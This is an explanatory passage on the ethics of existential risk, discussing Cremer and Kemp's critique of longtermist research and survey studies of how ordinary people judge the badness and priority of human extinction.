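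Cremer and Kemp's evidence that it is unusual is suggestive but thin. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some of those are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp also doubt that many people would equate Bostrom's "crunches", in which humanity survives but never becomes posthuman, with extinction in a nuclear war. They add that most researchers in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that billionaires provide much of the money.

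Cremer and Kemp worry about how governments might use the field's ideas. States have often used emergencies to take powers that they later kept, and no emergency sounds more serious than the end of humanity. Bostrom has discussed a system in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, in case some future technology makes mass destruction easy. He presented it as a response to a hypothetical danger, but they fear that a government could adopt it anyway.

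Their remedies are fairly modest. They want researchers to study what could kill everyone separately from whether extinction would be bad and which societies are best, and to state their moral assumptions openly. They also want the field to recruit people with a wider range of backgrounds and beliefs. Most importantly, they want assemblies of ordinary citizens to discuss proposed policies and decide whether to approve them.

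Cremer and Kemp argue that this would also lead to better decisions, citing a result by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. But the problem-solvers in Hong and Page's model all agree on which solutions are better. The result may give us a reason to involve more kinds of people in predicting disasters, but it doesn't help us decide what the future is for, because people disagree about which outcomes are better. Cremer and Kemp's argument that voters restrain decision-makers is more convincing. Citizens are unlikely to approve a plan to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of settling the galaxy.

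A majority can also be wrong, as majorities often have been about slavery and the rights of women. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be true. Future people may greatly outnumber us, but none of them can vote or attend an assembly, so even a perfectly democratic decision among the living could ignore almost everyone it affects. Assemblies can try to allow for this. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to plan as if they were living in 2060, and those residents tended to give more priority to long-term needs than residents who spoke for themselves.

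The majority may be wrong, which is a reason to give people time and information before they decide, and to stop any current majority from closing off the choices of later ones. It doesn't justify trusting a minority instead, because a minority can also be wrong and is harder to remove.

### What surveys show about lay opinion

We can check some claims about what most people think. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said it would. They also asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the answers averaged close to the middle of the scale. This gives Cremer and Kemp some support, since total utilitarians would say that the world plainly does get better.

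The main experiments tested Parfit's guess that most people would see the biggest difference between peace and a war that leaves some survivors. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. Schubert and colleagues used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the step from no deaths to 80 per cent or the step from 80 to 100 per cent was worse. Those who chose the second step found extinction *uniquely bad*.

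The samples were 1,251 members of the British public, 855 members of the American public, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who considered existential risk reduction the most important cause. The researchers randomly assigned people in each sample to versions of the question. One version replaced humans with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. A third kept the original outcomes but asked people to remember the long-term consequences. In the last version, survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression.

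| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | Supporters of existential risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages are the share of people giving the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad. In each group, between 8 and 34 per cent ranked the outcomes differently, and the researchers didn't ask them the further question. If we count everyone, the British figures for the plain version and the very good future fall to 19 and 67 per cent.

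Parfit was therefore right about most people's first reaction. Schubert and colleagues explain this reaction by saying that people focus on the victims and forget about the long term. The zebra and sterility versions fit the first part, because people presumably feel less strongly about dead zebras than about dead humans, and sterility kills nobody. But the American result for sterility was too close to the result for the plain version to rule out chance. The reminder fits the second part.

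The version with a very good future had the largest effect, but the reason is unclear. Unlike the plain version, it also guarantees that humanity recovers from the smaller catastrophe and says that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some participants may have cared about the lost happiness and others about the lost culture. Since the future was described as better in every conceivable way, participants could also imagine that it contained whatever they valued most, such as love or freedom. The results suggest that people care about the quality of the future, but they don't show which qualities people care about.

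Surveys like this can refute a claim that everybody already agrees, and they can show that people overlook something, but they can't establish which answer is right. They also don't show what people would think after a long discussion, and Schubert and colleagues warn against treating the answers as considered views. It would be just as wrong to treat the answers people give after a reminder as their considered views, because a different reminder, perhaps about the suffering a long future might contain, could have moved them the other way.

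Later research shows that people's answers depend heavily on the question. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China without repeating the comparison between 80 and 100 per cent. In each sample, 66 to 70 per cent said that extinction within about a century would be bad, and under 10 per cent said it would be good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die.

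In a survey of 185 Americans, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When the same researchers asked another 251 Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People also disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about any other issue on the list.

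The researchers then tried to change people's priorities. They asked some participants how likely a disaster that killed a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, then asked the same about extinction. Asking about the city first cut the typical answer for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but people still gave extinction about the same priority when they compared it directly with other issues. Training in how to multiply probabilities by stakes did not change their priorities either.

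Some people even gave conflicting answers. Of the 185 Americans, 71 per cent said that preventing extinction would deserve top priority only if extinction were more likely than they thought. So at least a third must have said both that it should be the top priority and that extinction wasn't likely enough for it to be. Members of a citizens' assembly could point out such conflicts to one another and decide which answer to keep, which a survey doesn't let people do.
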